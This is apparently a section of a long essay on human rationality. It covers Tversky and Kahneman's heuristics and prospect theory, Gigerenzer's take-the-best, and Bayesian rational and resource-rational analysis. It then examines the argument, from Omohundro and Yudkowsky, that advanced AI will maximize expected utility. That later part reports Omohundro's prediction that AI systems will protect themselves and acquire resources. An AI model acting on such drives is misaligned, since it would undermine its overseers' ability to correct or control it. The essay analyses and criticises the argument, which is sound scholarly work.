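Many faulty procedures would give 50% for Dick, so Tversky and Kahneman's inference depended on predicting which errors people would make. They looked for problems in which resemblance and probability would give different answers, measured resemblance with one group of people, and checked whether another group's probability judgments followed it. They compared this to the study of vision. People judge distance partly by how blurred an object looks, and the evidence is that they overestimate distances in haze and underestimate them on clear days.

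The judgments followed resemblance very closely. For Linda, the average rankings by probability and by resemblance correlated at 0.98. This is good evidence that people weren't applying Bayes' rule to the base rates. It is weaker evidence that they were computing a similarity, because another process might produce the same ranking. For example, people may have answered the reverse question of how probable Linda's description would be if she were a feminist bank teller. That probability can legitimately be higher than the probability of the same description for bank tellers in general.

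Tversky and Kahneman had a reply to this. In 1980 they asked 93 people to suppose that the tennis champion Björn Borg reached the next Wimbledon final. Seventy-two percent thought he was more likely to lose the first set but win the match than to lose the first set. The reverse question here would be how likely Borg is to reach the final given its result, which makes no sense.

A second difficulty concerns base rates. A review of the evidence, *Representativeness and fallacies of probability judgment*, argues that ignoring base rates is conceptually distinct from using representativeness, and that people do take them into account when they judge how confident to be. In the 1973 experiments, Kahneman and Tversky told one group that predictions from short personality sketches were right about 55% of the time, and told another group 27%. The second group was less confident (0.56 on average,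 compared with 0.70), but its predictions were hardly any closer to the base rates. People seem to have understood that the evidence was poor without letting this change their answers. Saying that they judged by resemblance describes their answers well but doesn't explain why the quality of the evidence affected their confidence and not their predictions.

### Framing and prospect theory

The same pair also studied choices. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), they asked 152 people to choose between two programs against a disease that was expected to kill 600. One would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Most people (72%) chose the certain program. Another group chose between the same programs described in terms of deaths. Either 400 people would die for certain, or there was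 a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. In that version, 78% chose the gamble.

Saving 200 of 600 people is the same outcome as 400 dying, so the wording should make no difference. If the two groups were alike, at least half of the people would have chosen the certain option in one version and the gamble in the other. No utility function over the number of survivors is consistent with both choices.

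Prospect theory was Kahneman and Tversky's model of such choices. As Kahneman and Tversky (1979), in *Prospect Theory*, describe it, a person first edits the options into a simpler form, then evaluates them and takes the one with the highest value. The theory replaces both parts of the expected-utility formula. Values attach to gains and losses from a reference point, not to final wealth, and decision weights take the place of probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, revised the model and fitted these functions to people's choices:

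$$v(x)=\begin{cases}x^{0.88} & x\ge 0\\ -2.25\,(-x)^{0.88} & x<0\end{cases}\qquad w(p)=\frac{p^{\gamma}}{\left(p^{\gamma}+(1-p)^{\gamma}\right)^{1/\gamma}}$$

The exponent below one makes each additional dollar, gained or lost, matter a little less than the one before. The factor of 2.25 makes a loss count more than twice as much as an equal gain. With $\gamma$ at about 0.61 for gains, the weighting function overweights small probabilities and underweights large ones, and is steepest near 0 and 1.

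This steepness accounts for the Allais choices in the first section. For a gamble that pays $x$ with probability $p$ and a smaller gain $y$ with probability $q$, the value is

$$V=w(p)\,v(x)+\left[w(p+q)-w(p)\right]v(y)$$

Someone who prefers a certain \$2,400 to the gamble with a 1% chance of nothing must have

$$\left[1-w(0.99)+w(0.33)\right]v(2400)>w(0.33)\,v(2500)$$

If the same person prefers a 33% chance of \$2,500 to a 34% chance of \$2,400, then $w(0.33)\,v(2500)>w(0.34)\,v(2400)$. Put together, the two inequalities require that

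$$1-w(0.99)>w(0.34)-w(0.33)$$

The last percentage point before certainty has to matter more than one in the middle of the scale. With the fitted function, the two sides of the inequality are about 0.088 and 0.005, so it holds easily. Under expected utility, $w(p)=p$, so both sides are 0.01 and the inequality fails.

Prospect theory therefore keeps the maximizing form. Its agent, much like the expected-utility maximizer, assigns a number to every option and picks the highest. The theory is a rival version of claim 2, that simple functions predict choices in new cases. But Tversky and Kahneman offered it as a description of how people choose, and kept expected utility as the standard of rationality. Their *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* describes expected utility as a model of an idealized decision maker, never meant to describe real people.

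It also does not quite fit with the heuristics. Few people can do the calculation above in their heads, so it is most plausible as an as-if model, whereas representativeness was supposed to describe what people actually do. It still gives each option a single value, which is hard to reconcile with preference reversals, in which people choose one gamble but put a higher price on the other.

### What the authors claimed and what readers made of it

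Tversky and Kahneman called the heuristics "highly economical and usually effective" in their 1974 article. In 1983 they warned that they had designed their problems to elicit conjunction errors, so the results did not give an unbiased estimate of how common such errors are. People may therefore rarely make the mistake in daily life, even though 85% made it on the Linda problem.

Many readers drew a darker conclusion. Lejarraga and Hertwig quote the psychologists Nisbett and Borgida, who in 1975 saw "bleak implications for human rationality", and the economist Richard Thaler, who thought mental illusions were the rule rather than the exception. In *Reason and Rationality*, Samuels, Stich and Faucher (1999) call the general form of this view the pessimistic interpretation. It holds that ordinary people lack the underlying competence for many reasoning tasks and must rely on error-prone shortcuts.

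Kahneman and Tversky are partly responsible for this reading. In 1972 they called their results discouraging for anyone who wished to see man as a reasonable intuitive statistician. Discussing the hospital problem, they also wrote that the effect of sample size is evidently not among people's intuitions, which is a claim about competence. Lejarraga and Hertwig point out that Kahneman and Tversky called heuristics useful but never tested how useful they were.

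The new view spread fast. By August 2020 the 1974 article had 15,159 citations in the Scopus database, and Peterson and Beach's favorable review of 1967 had 497. In 1984 Lee Roy Beach, who cowrote that review, and Jay Christensen-Szalanski reported a citation bias. Among the articles from 1972 to 1981 that they classified, the 47 that found poor judgment averaged 27.8 citations, and the 37 that found good judgment averaged 4.7. In 1993 Richard Robins and Kenneth Craik disputed that the field had such a general bias. A few famous papers can raise an average a lot, and a paper may be cited for its new theory rather than for finding poor judgment. Still, anyone who learned about human judgment from the most cited papers would have seen a far higher proportion of poor judgment than someone who read all the published articles.

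### Can an experiment show that people are irrational?

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen argued in 1981 that experiments can't show that people are irrational. He relied on a distinction from linguistics between competence, the grammar a speaker has internalized, and performance, which includes slips of the tongue. Linguists work out a language's grammar from its speakers' intuitions, so they could hardly discover that all the speakers have the grammar wrong. Cohen thought the norms of reasoning also rest on ordinary people's considered intuitions. If so, an experiment can't reveal that people's competence is faulty, though it may catch them in a slip or trick them with artificial conditions, or the experimenter may have the wrong norm.

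The suggestion that the experimenters have the wrong norm is plausible for some base-rate problems, and Gigerenzer later argued over it with Kahneman and Tversky. But it fails for the Linda problem because, as Tversky and Kahneman note, the conjunction rule also holds in nonstandard theories of probability, including one that Cohen had developed. When the researchers confronted 24 of the physicians with their errors, the physicians did not defend their answers, and most seemed surprised and dismayed. Cohen could fairly reply that their dismay shows they had the competence to recognize a mistake. But when 58 undergraduates read an argument for each answer to the Linda problem, 65% found the argument from resemblance more convincing than the valid one.

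Some of these errors were familiar long before psychologists had laboratories, so they don't arise only under artificial conditions. *Laplace's theories of cognitive illusions, heuristics, and biases* (Miller and Gelman, 2018) quotes the mathematician Laplace on men who longed for a son and grew anxious when they heard that many boys had been born that month, because they thought girls were now due.

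Nisbett, Krantz and colleagues (1983), in *The Use of Statistical Heuristics in Everyday Inductive Reasoning*, reject Cohen's criticisms but are fairly optimistic about people's abilities. If a man says he can't understand why all nine of his grandchildren are boys, we see why he is puzzled. The same remark sounds odd from a man whose three grandchildren are all boys. People who notice the difference have some grasp of sample size, although most of the students overlooked it in the hospital problem. On this view, people have statistical intuitions but apply them selectively, more often when the role of chance is obvious, and training helps.

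This seems the most sensible position, and it makes the question of competence less pressing. Someone predicting answers to the Linda problem needs to know that most undergraduates will get it wrong, and calling the error irrationality or a slip doesn't change the prediction.

### Replications

The main effects have replicated reliably. In 2014 the Many Labs project retested 13 psychological findings with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples. The anchoring effect was larger than in the original research, and the disease problem again produced its effect, though a smaller one. In 2020 Kai Ruggeri and colleagues gave the choices from the 1979 paper on prospect theory to 4,098 people in 19 countries and found the original pattern for 94% of the items, though it was often weaker.

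A well-known 1985 result from the same tradition has held up less well. Thomas Gilovich, Robert Vallone and Tversky concluded that basketball fans are wrong to believe in the "hot hand", the idea that a player who has just made several shots is more likely to make the next. Miller and Gelman report that both key analyses were invalid. A reanalysis of the same data found that players did have hot streaks, and that people who believed in them could predict shots better than chance.

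## Ecological and resource rationality as partial returns

In the 1990s psychologists began to argue again that people judge well, but they disagreed about what judging well means. Gigerenzer's group stopped using probability theory as the general standard. Researchers working on rational analysis, and later on resource rationality, kept probability theory but used it to work out the best answer for someone in a particular environment or with little time to think. They then compared people's answers with that one.

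Both groups drew on Herbert Simon, the psychologist and economist who introduced bounded rationality. *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way* (Gigerenzer and Goldstein, 1996) quotes his comparison of rational behavior to a pair of scissors, in which one blade is the structure of the task and the other is the computing power of whoever is doing it. Someone who studies only the mind will see mostly its limits. The gray-sky walker's rule, for example, looks crude to someone who doesn't know the town's weather.

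### Natural frequencies and fair questions

Samuels, Stich and Bishop, in *Ending the Rationality Wars*, describe a problem that researchers gave to faculty, staff and students at Harvard Medical School in 1978. One person in 1,000 has a disease, and the test for it has a false positive rate of 5%. What is the chance that someone who tests positive has the disease? If the test never misses a case, Bayes' rule gives

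$$\frac{0.001\times 1}{0.001\times 1+0.999\times 0.05}\approx 0.02$$

Only 18% of the Harvard group gave an answer close to 2%, and 45% answered 95%.

In *Are humans good intuitive statisticians after all?*, Cosmides and Tooby (1996) rewrote the problem in counts. One American in 1,000 has the disease and tests positive, and 50 out of every 1,000 healthy people also test positive. They asked subjects how many of the people who test positive have the disease. The Bayesian answer was given by 76% of subjects, and by 92% in the condition that Cosmides and Tooby considered closest to natural circumstances.

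Psychologists call such counts natural frequencies when they match what a person would get by tallying cases one at a time. These counts already include the base rate, because a rare disease produces few sick people to count. Bayes' rule then reduces to dividing the number of sick people who test positive by the number of all people who test positive, which gives about 1 in 51.

Cosmides and Tooby argue that natural selection would have favored mechanisms that work on counts, because our ancestors encountered events one after another and never saw a percentage. The results fit this account, but they also fit the simpler explanation that counts make the arithmetic easier. The rewritten problem also stated that the test detects every case, which the original had left readers to assume, so the change of format may not explain the whole rise from 18% to 76%.

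Overconfidence is another error that can depend on which questions are asked. Hertwig and Ortmann, in *The Cognitive Illusion Controversy*, imagine someone who knows only which Australian city is the capital and guesses that it is larger than whichever city it is paired with. Among the country's 20 largest cities, this guess is right 74% of the time, so about 74% confidence in it would be reasonable. But if an experimenter pairs Canberra only with the five larger cities, this person will get every question wrong and appear badly overconfident.

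Gigerenzer and two colleagues tested this idea in 1991. People who compared randomly chosen pairs of German cities were right 71.7% of the time, and their average confidence was 70.8%. On a selected set of general-knowledge questions, they were right 52.9% of the time, and their average confidence was 66.7%. A later review of 130 data sets also found large overconfidence on selected questions and almost none on representative ones.

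These experiments raise people's scores without changing the scoring standard. Cosmides and Tooby graded their subjects by Bayes' rule, just as Kahneman and Tversky would have. Gigerenzer's more radical proposal was to judge a rule by how often it gives the right answer in the world, whether or not it follows probability theory.

### Take-the-best

His group's main example is a rule for deciding which of two things is larger, more expensive or otherwise higher on some scale. Gigerenzer and Goldstein call it take-the-best. For the question of which of two German cities has more inhabitants, it works like this:

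1. If you recognize only one of the cities, choose that one. If you recognize neither, guess.
2. If you recognize both, think of the best cue you haven't tried yet, such as whether a city has a major-league soccer team.
3. If one city has the feature and the other doesn't, as far as you know, choose the city that has it and stop.
4. Otherwise go back to step 2. If you run out of cues, guess.

The best cue is the one with the highest validity, which is how often it points to the larger city in pairs where only one city has the feature. Here are two imaginary cities with the real validities of six cues:

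| Cue | Validity | City A | City B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| National capital | 1.00 | no | no |
| Once an exposition site | 0.91 | no | no |
| Major-league soccer team | 0.87 | yes | no |
| On the intercity train line | 0.78 | no | yes |
| State capital | 0.77 | no | yes |
| University | 0.71 | no | yes |

Someone using take-the-best passes over the first two cues, because the cities don't differ on them, and chooses City A on the third. The last three cues all favor City B, but the person never considers them. Someone who added up the validities would give A 0.87 points and B 2.26, and choose B.

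Gigerenzer and Goldstein simulated people with different amounts of knowledge and had them judge which city was larger in every pair of the 83 German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants. Take-the-best was right 65.8% of the time on average. Multiple regression, the standard statistical method for finding the best weights for a set of cues, was right 65.7% of the time, although it used the cities' actual populations to calculate its weights. Take-the-best looked up an average of 5.9 pieces of information out of 20.

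A tie on one data set could be luck, so the group repeated the contest on 20 data sets. This time they also tested each method on cases that had played no part in fitting it. Todd and Gigerenzer (2000), in *Précis of Simple heuristics that make us smart*, report these averages:

| Method | Cues used | Correct on the fitted data | Correct on new data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
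| Counting cues for and against | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |
| Minimalist (cues in random order) | 2.2 | 69% | 65% |

Regression fitted the old data best but lost nine percentage points on new data, while take-the-best lost four and finished a modest three points ahead. Yet Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) recall in *Homo Heuristicus* that when they asked experienced decision theorists to guess the result, every guess put take-the-best behind, usually by 5 to 10 points. Ward Edwards was so surprised by the result that he wrote a limerick about it.

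The Minimalist rule in the last row takes cues in random order, so someone using it can conclude that A is larger than B, B larger than C, and C larger than A. These judgments violate transitivity, yet on the German cities the rule was only 1.1 percentage points less accurate than the best methods. An agent can therefore be incoherent and still be right nearly as often as a coherent one.

The contests measured how well take-the-best works, not whether people use it. Gigerenzer and Goldstein assumed that people do. In later experiments, Arndt Bröder found that many people didn't follow the rule, and that more did when they had to pay for information.

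### Why ignoring information can help

The formula from the first section, in which mean squared error equals squared bias plus variance, explains this. Suppose someone wants to estimate the average of a quantity whose standard deviation is 10. The mean of $n$ observations has no bias, and its variance is $100/n$. A fixed guess that ignores the observations has no variance, but if it is off by 3, its squared bias is 9. With four observations, the mean has an expected squared error of 25, so the guess is better. With 25 observations, the mean's expected squared error falls to 4, so the mean is better.

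Models with many adjustable parameters have the same problem as the mean of a few observations. Gigerenzer and Brighton fitted polynomial curves to samples of 30 daily temperatures from London in 2000. More complicated curves fitted the samples better, but a fairly simple curve, of degree 4, was best at predicting temperatures outside the samples.

Take-the-best ignores how cues depend on one another. The soccer cue's validity of 0.87 is calculated from all pairs in which one city has a team and the other doesn't. But the rule uses this cue only when the first two don't distinguish between the cities, and it might be more or less reliable in those pairs. A version that Gigerenzer and Brighton call greedy accounts for this dependence by recalculating each cue's validity for the pairs that remain. Each estimate is then based on fewer cases, so the order of the cues depends more on which cases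 happened to be in the sample. The greedy version fits the data better but predicts less accurately on the German cities.

In one artificial environment that Gigerenzer and Brighton built, take-the-best predicted better than the greedy version. In another it predicted worse, even though it had no bias there. Nearly all the difference in both cases came from variance. The result supports their claim that no heuristic is good or bad in itself. We therefore can't infer from take-the-best's success on the German cities how it will do on a new problem.

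Gigerenzer's group uses "less-is-more effect" for any case in which additional information or computation makes judgments worse even when it costs nothing. Another example involves step 1 of take-the-best. Suppose someone knows nothing about German cities except which names sound familiar, and that a familiar city is larger than an unfamiliar one 80% of the time. If this person recognizes half of the cities, about half of all pairs contain exactly one familiar name, and the expected score is

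$$0.5\times 0.8+0.5\times 0.5=0.65$$

Someone who recognizes all of the cities can never use the rule and scores 50%. The calculation assumes that recognition stays 80% valid no matter how many cities a person has heard of, and that hearing of a city teaches them nothing else about it. Real learners rarely fit these assumptions, but American students did answer slightly more questions correctly about German cities than about American ones.

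### Small worlds and large worlds

A rule that violates the axioms can be accurate, and Gigerenzer argues that nobody has to obey them in general. He adds that the founders of the theory never said otherwise. He finds no normative reading of the axioms in von Neumann and Morgenstern's book, and he notes that Savage thought his own theory applied only in a small world, where the agent knows every possible future state and every consequence of its actions.

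Roulette and a slot machine with undisclosed odds are both small worlds, but only roulette has known probabilities. Launching a new product belongs to a large world, because things may happen that nobody has thought of, and nobody can assign probabilities to those. Other problems are well defined but too big to solve. A salesman who wants the shortest round trip through $n$ towns has $(n-1)!/2$ routes to choose from, which for 61 towns is more than the number of atoms in the universe. Savage thought it would be ridiculous to apply his theory to large worlds or to problems too big to solve.

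Gigerenzer is right that Savage was cautious, but that caution only partly defends people's choices. Savage still treated the axioms as a norm within a small world. When he found that he had made the Allais choices himself, he decided that he had made a mistake and changed one of them. Most of the problems from the 1970s are small worlds too, since the experimenter states all the options and often the probabilities. The large-world argument therefore can't justify choosing differently when the same program is described as saving 200 people or as letting 400 die. It does give a reason to doubt that we can learn much from such errors about how people manage when they start a business or choose a career.

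### The 1996 exchange

Gigerenzer (1991) argued that most of the errors reported in the literature do not violate probability theory. On the frequentist view, a probability is the relative frequency of an event in some class of events. A single event, such as Linda's being a bank teller, has no probability, so no judgment about its probability can violate the theory. Kahneman and Tversky replied in *Psychological Review* in 1996, and the journal printed Gigerenzer's answer alongside.

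Kahneman and Tversky called Gigerenzer's position "normative agnosticism" and objected that it excludes some of the most important decisions in people's lives, which concern events that happen only once. They also pointed out that they had discovered the effect of frequencies themselves, with their 1983 question about heart attacks. People also make systematic errors about frequencies, as in the experiment with the letter K.

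Samuels and colleagues add a good argument against the frequentist defense. If a question about Linda's probability is meaningless, people should respond "Huh?", and those who answer with a number are still making some kind of mistake. It would also be odd for thousands of people to answer a meaningless question in the same systematic way.

Gigerenzer's criticism of the experiments themselves is more persuasive. In the engineer–lawyer problem, the subjects read that the descriptions were a random sample, but the experimenters had made them up. When Gigerenzer and two colleagues let people draw the descriptions from a real urn, most of the base-rate neglect went away. People often respond differently to probabilities they experience than to ones they only read about.

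He also complained that representativeness and availability were labels, not models, because nobody had specified when people use each heuristic or what steps it involves. Kahneman and Tversky answered that an experimenter can measure representativeness without a theory of how it works, and that it would be unwise to insist on process models. They had measured it, and it predicted people's rankings very well. But its predictions are less exact than those of take-the-best, which makes a definite prediction for any pair of cities once we know what a person knows about them.

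### Which tool from the toolbox?

Gigerenzer's group describes the mind as an adaptive toolbox of heuristics, each suited to certain environments. Critics asked how the mind decides which tool to use. If it calculates which heuristic will work best, it has to do the kind of optimizing that the heuristics were supposed to make unnecessary. If it has no good way of choosing, it will often use heuristics in environments where they fail.

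The problem itself sometimes determines which heuristic people can use. Recognition, for example, doesn't help when both names are familiar. Learning can explain more of the choice. In 2006 Jörg Rieskamp and Philipp Otto proposed that people come to favor whichever strategy has worked before, and in their experiments people did move toward take-the-best where it worked well and toward weighing all the cues where that worked better. This explanation is reasonable, but it applies only where people get feedback. Without a theory of how people select heuristics, a modeler can explain almost any answer afterward by naming a heuristic that would have produced it.

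The success of simple rules is also compatible with Bayesian statistics. In *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors* (2018), Paula Parpart, Matt Jones and Bradley Love proved that take-the-best and simple counting are limiting cases of Bayesian inference, in which the reasoner has an infinitely strong prior belief about how the cues work. Ordinary regression is the opposite extreme, with no prior belief. Intermediate models, which gave some cues less weight without ignoring them, did better than both extremes in all their simulations. On this account, simple rules beat regression because they make a roughly correct assumption about the world, and a good Bayesian with the same assumption would do at least as well.

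### Rational analysis

The psychologist John Anderson had already suggested that people might be fairly described as good Bayesians, provided the modeler described their environment correctly. His method, which he named rational analysis in 1990, starts with what a mental ability is for and what the environment is like. The modeler works out the best behavior under those conditions, assuming as little as possible about the mind's limits, and then compares it with what people do.

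Forgetting is Anderson's best-known case. If memory exists to make available what we are likely to need, things should become harder to recall as the chance of needing them falls. In 1991 Anderson and Lael Schooler measured that chance in newspaper headlines, in parents' speech to children and in Anderson's email. The longer a word or a correspondent had been absent, the less likely it was to appear on a given day, and the chance fell along much the same curve as human forgetting. Forgetting may therefore be a good fit to the environment rather than a defect of memory.

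Griffiths and Tenenbaum applied the same method to everyday guesses in *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition* (2006). They asked students questions such as how much a film will earn in total if it has taken a certain amount so far, or how long a man will live if he is now 18. If we might have come across the film at any point in its run, a total of $T$ has a posterior probability proportional to

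$$p(T)\times\frac{1}{T}\qquad\text{for } T\ge t$$

where $t$ is the amount so far and $p(T)$ is the prior, the distribution of totals for films in general. The best guess is the median of this distribution, and it depends on the shape of the prior. Life spans cluster around an average, so for a young man we should guess roughly that average, and for a very old one a few years more than his present age. Film earnings are different, because a few films earn vastly more than the rest. If the prior falls off as $T^{-\gamma}$, the best guess is

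$$T^*=2^{1/\gamma}\,t$$

so we should multiply the amount so far by a constant.

Griffiths and Tenenbaum took the priors from real records. The students' median guesses were close to the Bayesian ones and followed the right pattern for films, poems, life spans, the terms of US representatives and several other things. For the reigns of pharaohs, the guesses followed the right pattern but were too long.

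These results support an as-if model. Todd and Gigerenzer make the same point about Anderson's work, which sets a realistic standard for behavior but doesn't identify a mental mechanism that could meet it. The medians also describe a group, which can look like an ideal Bayesian even if none of its members is one. In 2008 Michael Mozer, Harold Pashler and Hadjar Homaei showed that the medians would look much the same if each student had remembered only two examples and used a simple rule. The spread of the individual answers fitted that explanation better than one in which every student knew the whole distribution.

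### Resource rationality

Lieder and Griffiths extended the approach from the environment to the mind's own limits. Their 2020 article *Resource-rational analysis* defines the best strategy for a mind as the one that does best after paying for its own computation. Slightly simplified, the definition is

$$h^*=\arg\max_{h\in H}\ \mathbb{E}\left[u(\text{result of }h)-\text{cost}(h)\right]$$

where $H$ is the set of strategies that the mind is able to carry out, $u$ is the utility of the result, and the cost covers time and mental effort. The average is over the situations that the mind usually faces. This is a version of claim 2, that a simple utility function predicts behavior in new cases, with thinking itself as one of the things that has a price.

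Anchoring shows how the definition works. Lieder, Griffiths and two colleagues modeled it in 2018 as a series of small adjustments away from a starting number. Each adjustment takes the same amount of time but reduces the expected error by less than the one before. Eventually another adjustment isn't worth the time, and a person who stops there gives an answer still biased toward the starting number.

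The wheel-of-fortune experiment can illustrate this. Starting numbers of 10 and 65 led to median estimates of 25 and 45, so about 36% of the original difference remained. We would see this if people with unlimited time would settle on about 34, each adjustment removed 40% of the remaining distance to that number, and everyone stopped after two adjustments. For someone starting at 10, the first three adjustments would bring the estimate closer by 9.4, 5.7 and 3.4 points. If making an adjustment is as unpleasant as being wrong by 5 points, the third isn't worth making, and neither is the third for someone starting at 65, which would gain 4.5 points.

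Todd and Gigerenzer objected to this style of explanation in 2000. To know when more thinking stops being worthwhile, a mind would have to weigh the benefits of thinking against the time and effort it takes, and that calculation could take more computation than the original problem. Lieder and Griffiths suggest that evolution or learning may have found a good strategy, which people then carry out without solving the equation each time they estimate something. This avoids the regress, but it leaves open how close to the optimum evolution and learning get.

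### Can a rational model fit anything?

The numbers in the anchoring illustration are suspicious because they were chosen to reproduce the two medians. Edwards's adjustable weight raised the same worry. A student who always multiplies a film's earnings by 1.5 is a perfect Bayesian if $\gamma=1.71$, as is one who always doubles them if $\gamma=1$. If the modeler may infer the prior from the answers, every multiplier above one is optimal. In 2012 Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis criticized much of Bayesian psychology as "just-so stories" of this kind. A modeler who can also choose the costs has even more freedom to fit the answers.

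Griffiths and three colleagues replied that Bayesian theory is a framework for building models, and that experiments test the particular models. That is true, but it means the success of one model is little evidence that people are rational in general. As with Edwards's weight, the better defense is to measure the prior or the cost independently of people's answers. Griffiths and Tenenbaum did this by taking their priors from records. They had no records of how long people wait on the telephone, so they inferred that prior from the students' guesses, which makes that case much weaker evidence.

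If people trade accuracy against effort, they should adjust more from a starting number when the penalty for error is larger, and less when the penalty for taking time is larger. Tversky and Kahneman's finding that payment didn't reduce anchoring seems to conflict with this theory. Lieder and colleagues answer that people who don't know whether to move up or down from an arbitrary number gain little by trying harder. In two experiments, they controlled what people knew and varied the two penalties separately. People adjusted as predicted, whether they or the experimenters supplied the starting number. The theory could have failed this test, so the result is more convincing than any fit to existing data.

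### How much of the dispute was real

Samuels and colleagues think most of the dispute between Gigerenzer's side and Kahneman and Tversky's came from exaggeration. Kahneman and Tversky sometimes wrote as if people had only faulty heuristics, and their critics sometimes wrote as if cognitive illusions disappeared. When they were careful, both sides held that people reason badly about many problems and well about many others. Gigerenzer has taught about 1,000 gynecologists to interpret screening results. About 80% of them couldn't do it beforehand, and almost all could after an hour of working with natural frequencies. Samuels and colleagues point out that improving people's reasoning in this way would make no sense unless something had been wrong with it.

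They do find real disagreements about how to apply probability theory to particular problems, whether the heuristics are precise enough to explain anything, and what "probability" means. Gigerenzer rejected their attempt at reconciliation. He thought they had treated the dispute as one about how far people fall short of a norm, when it was about which norm to use.

He is right that this question remains open, but it matters less for prediction than for praise or blame. Both sides expect most doctors to misread a positive test when the figures are given as percentages and to do much better when the figures are given as counts.

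## The argument that advanced AI will maximize expected utility

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will share certain tendencies "unless explicitly counteracted". He predicted that they would try to act as economic theory says a rational agent should, and that they would eventually succeed where people had failed in the experiments of the 1970s. He also expected them to protect themselves and acquire resources. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, developed the argument about rationality in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017).

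The philosopher Adam Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, reconstructs the argument roughly as follows:

1. If an agent's preferences violate the axioms of expected-utility theory, someone can exploit it by offering a series of trades that it will accept and that together guarantee it a loss by its own standards.
2. Advanced AI will not be exploitable in this way.
3. So advanced AI will satisfy the axioms.
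4. Any agent that satisfies the axioms acts as if it maximized the expected value of some utility function.
5. So advanced AI will act as if it maximized expected utility.

Premise 4 is von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, so the dispute is about the first two premises and what the conclusion means. Read literally, the conclusion is claim 1 from the first section, that some utility function fits the agent's behavior. Forecasting what AI will do requires claim 2, that a simple utility function over outcomes predicts the agent's behavior in new cases. Omohundro also expected AI systems to represent their utility functions explicitly, which partly commits him to claim 3, that the agent computes expected utilities internally.

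### The money pump

Yudkowsky's example of an exploitable agent is someone who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. He charges a penny for only one of the swaps, but the pump also works with a fee for every trade. Suppose this person will pay a cent for each swap to a preferred topping, and starts with a slice of mushroom pizza and a dollar:

| Trade | Slice afterward | Cents left |
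| --- | --- | --- |
| None yet | Mushroom | 100 |
| Mushroom for pineapple | Pineapple | 99 |
| Pineapple for onion | Onion | 98 |
| Onion for mushroom | Mushroom | 97 |

The person has the original slice back and is three cents poorer. The person still finds the same trades attractive, so after 33 rounds they have a slice of mushroom pizza and one cent. Refusing every trade would have left them with the same slice and a dollar. Yudkowsky calls accepting the trades a dominated strategy, meaning some other strategy does strictly better.

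No utility function over toppings fits these preferences. It would need

$$u(\text{onion})>u(\text{pineapple})>u(\text{mushroom})>u(\text{onion})$$

which makes a number larger than itself. Yudkowsky's general idea is that whenever we can't fit a utility function to an agent, we can find a loss of this kind.

Inconsistent exchange rates also lead to losses. In another of his examples, Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends up with 5 apples and 1 orange, so she has lost 3 apples, however much she likes oranges. Inconsistent beliefs can lead to losses too. Someone who thinks a coin has a 60% chance of heads and a 70% chance of tails should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays \$1 on heads and 70 cents for one that pays \$1 on tails. Together the tickets cost \$1.30 and pay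 exactly \$1, so the buyer loses 30 cents whichever way the coin lands.

The pizza pump works only if the person's tastes stay the same and the person considers each trade separately. It also depends on how we describe the outcomes. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts gives the example of a traveler who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The traveler ends up in the same place with less money, but the airline hasn't exploited the traveler, who wanted the visit.

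### Why advanced AI would avoid exploitation

Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a short lecture on his paper, explains why he expected premise 2 to hold. Traders have an incentive to find one another's inconsistencies and take money from them, and competing species similarly exploit one another's weaknesses. Markets and natural selection therefore push agents toward rationality, but only where competitors are currently exploiting a weakness. An AI that could examine and modify itself would consider every possible weakness, and it would have a reason to remove each one that didn't take too many resources to fix.

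Yudkowsky concedes that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, but argues that a machine far more intelligent than we are could still look coherent to us, because we might not be able to spot its remaining mistakes. This makes the forecast harder to refute by pointing to the limits of computation. It also weakens the forecast, since an agent can look coherent to an observer who has no idea what it will do next.

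*AI prediction case study 5*, which assesses Omohundro's paper as a forecast, objects that the expected-utility theorem doesn't directly imply that an AI will be driven to become a maximizer. Whether an agent that violates the axioms will change depends on whether it notices the violation, cares about it and can do anything about it.

### Every behavior fits some utility function

Suppose that premises 1 and 2 are both true. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) that we would still have learned nothing about what the AI will do. His argument uses the trick from the first section for making a rock a utility maximizer. Let $h$ be everything that has happened so far and $a$ an action, and define

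$$U(h,a)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the agent would in fact take } a \text{ after } h\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The agent scores 1 at every step, and no other behavior scores higher. Shah applies this to a robot that just twitches and to an agent that always chooses the action whose name starts with the letter A. Both maximize expected utility in the sense of claim 1. Nobody can exploit them, because they don't seem to want anything they could lose.

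The trick is also a problem for premise 1, because it lets us describe even the standard example of an exploitable agent as maximizing utility. We can say that the pizza eater valued pineapple at noon, onion a minute later and mushroom a minute after that, and was glad to pay three cents for the sequence.

Defenders of the argument reply that they have simple utility functions over outcomes in mind. Imagine a robot on a long track that makes 20 moves, each one step left or right. It can do this in $2^{20}$ ways, or about a million, and Shah's construction makes every one of them optimal for some utility function. Suppose the robot finishes at a charging station four steps to the right. We can't use a function that merely records its moves to predict what it would do if somebody shoved it two steps to the left partway through. If its utility depends only on finishing at the station, we can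 predict that it will make up those two steps.

There are good reasons to expect AI to be more like the second robot. Shah himself thinks an explicitly represented utility function would have to be relatively simple, and that maximizing it would usually produce goal-directed behavior. He also agrees that nobody would build the twitching robot. Developers who train agents by reinforcement learning often reward results, so an agent that pays to go in circles will tend to score badly.

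However, none of these reasons to think that AI will care about outcomes comes from the money pump. The argument needs them as an additional premise, and whether they hold depends on how people build and train AI. Simplicity isn't enough by itself, because simple utility functions can also assign value to actions. A trading program might value profit but count each lie it tells as worse than any loss. It would be consistent and could be very good at trading, but would behave differently from a program that values only profit.

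### An agent that can't rank its options

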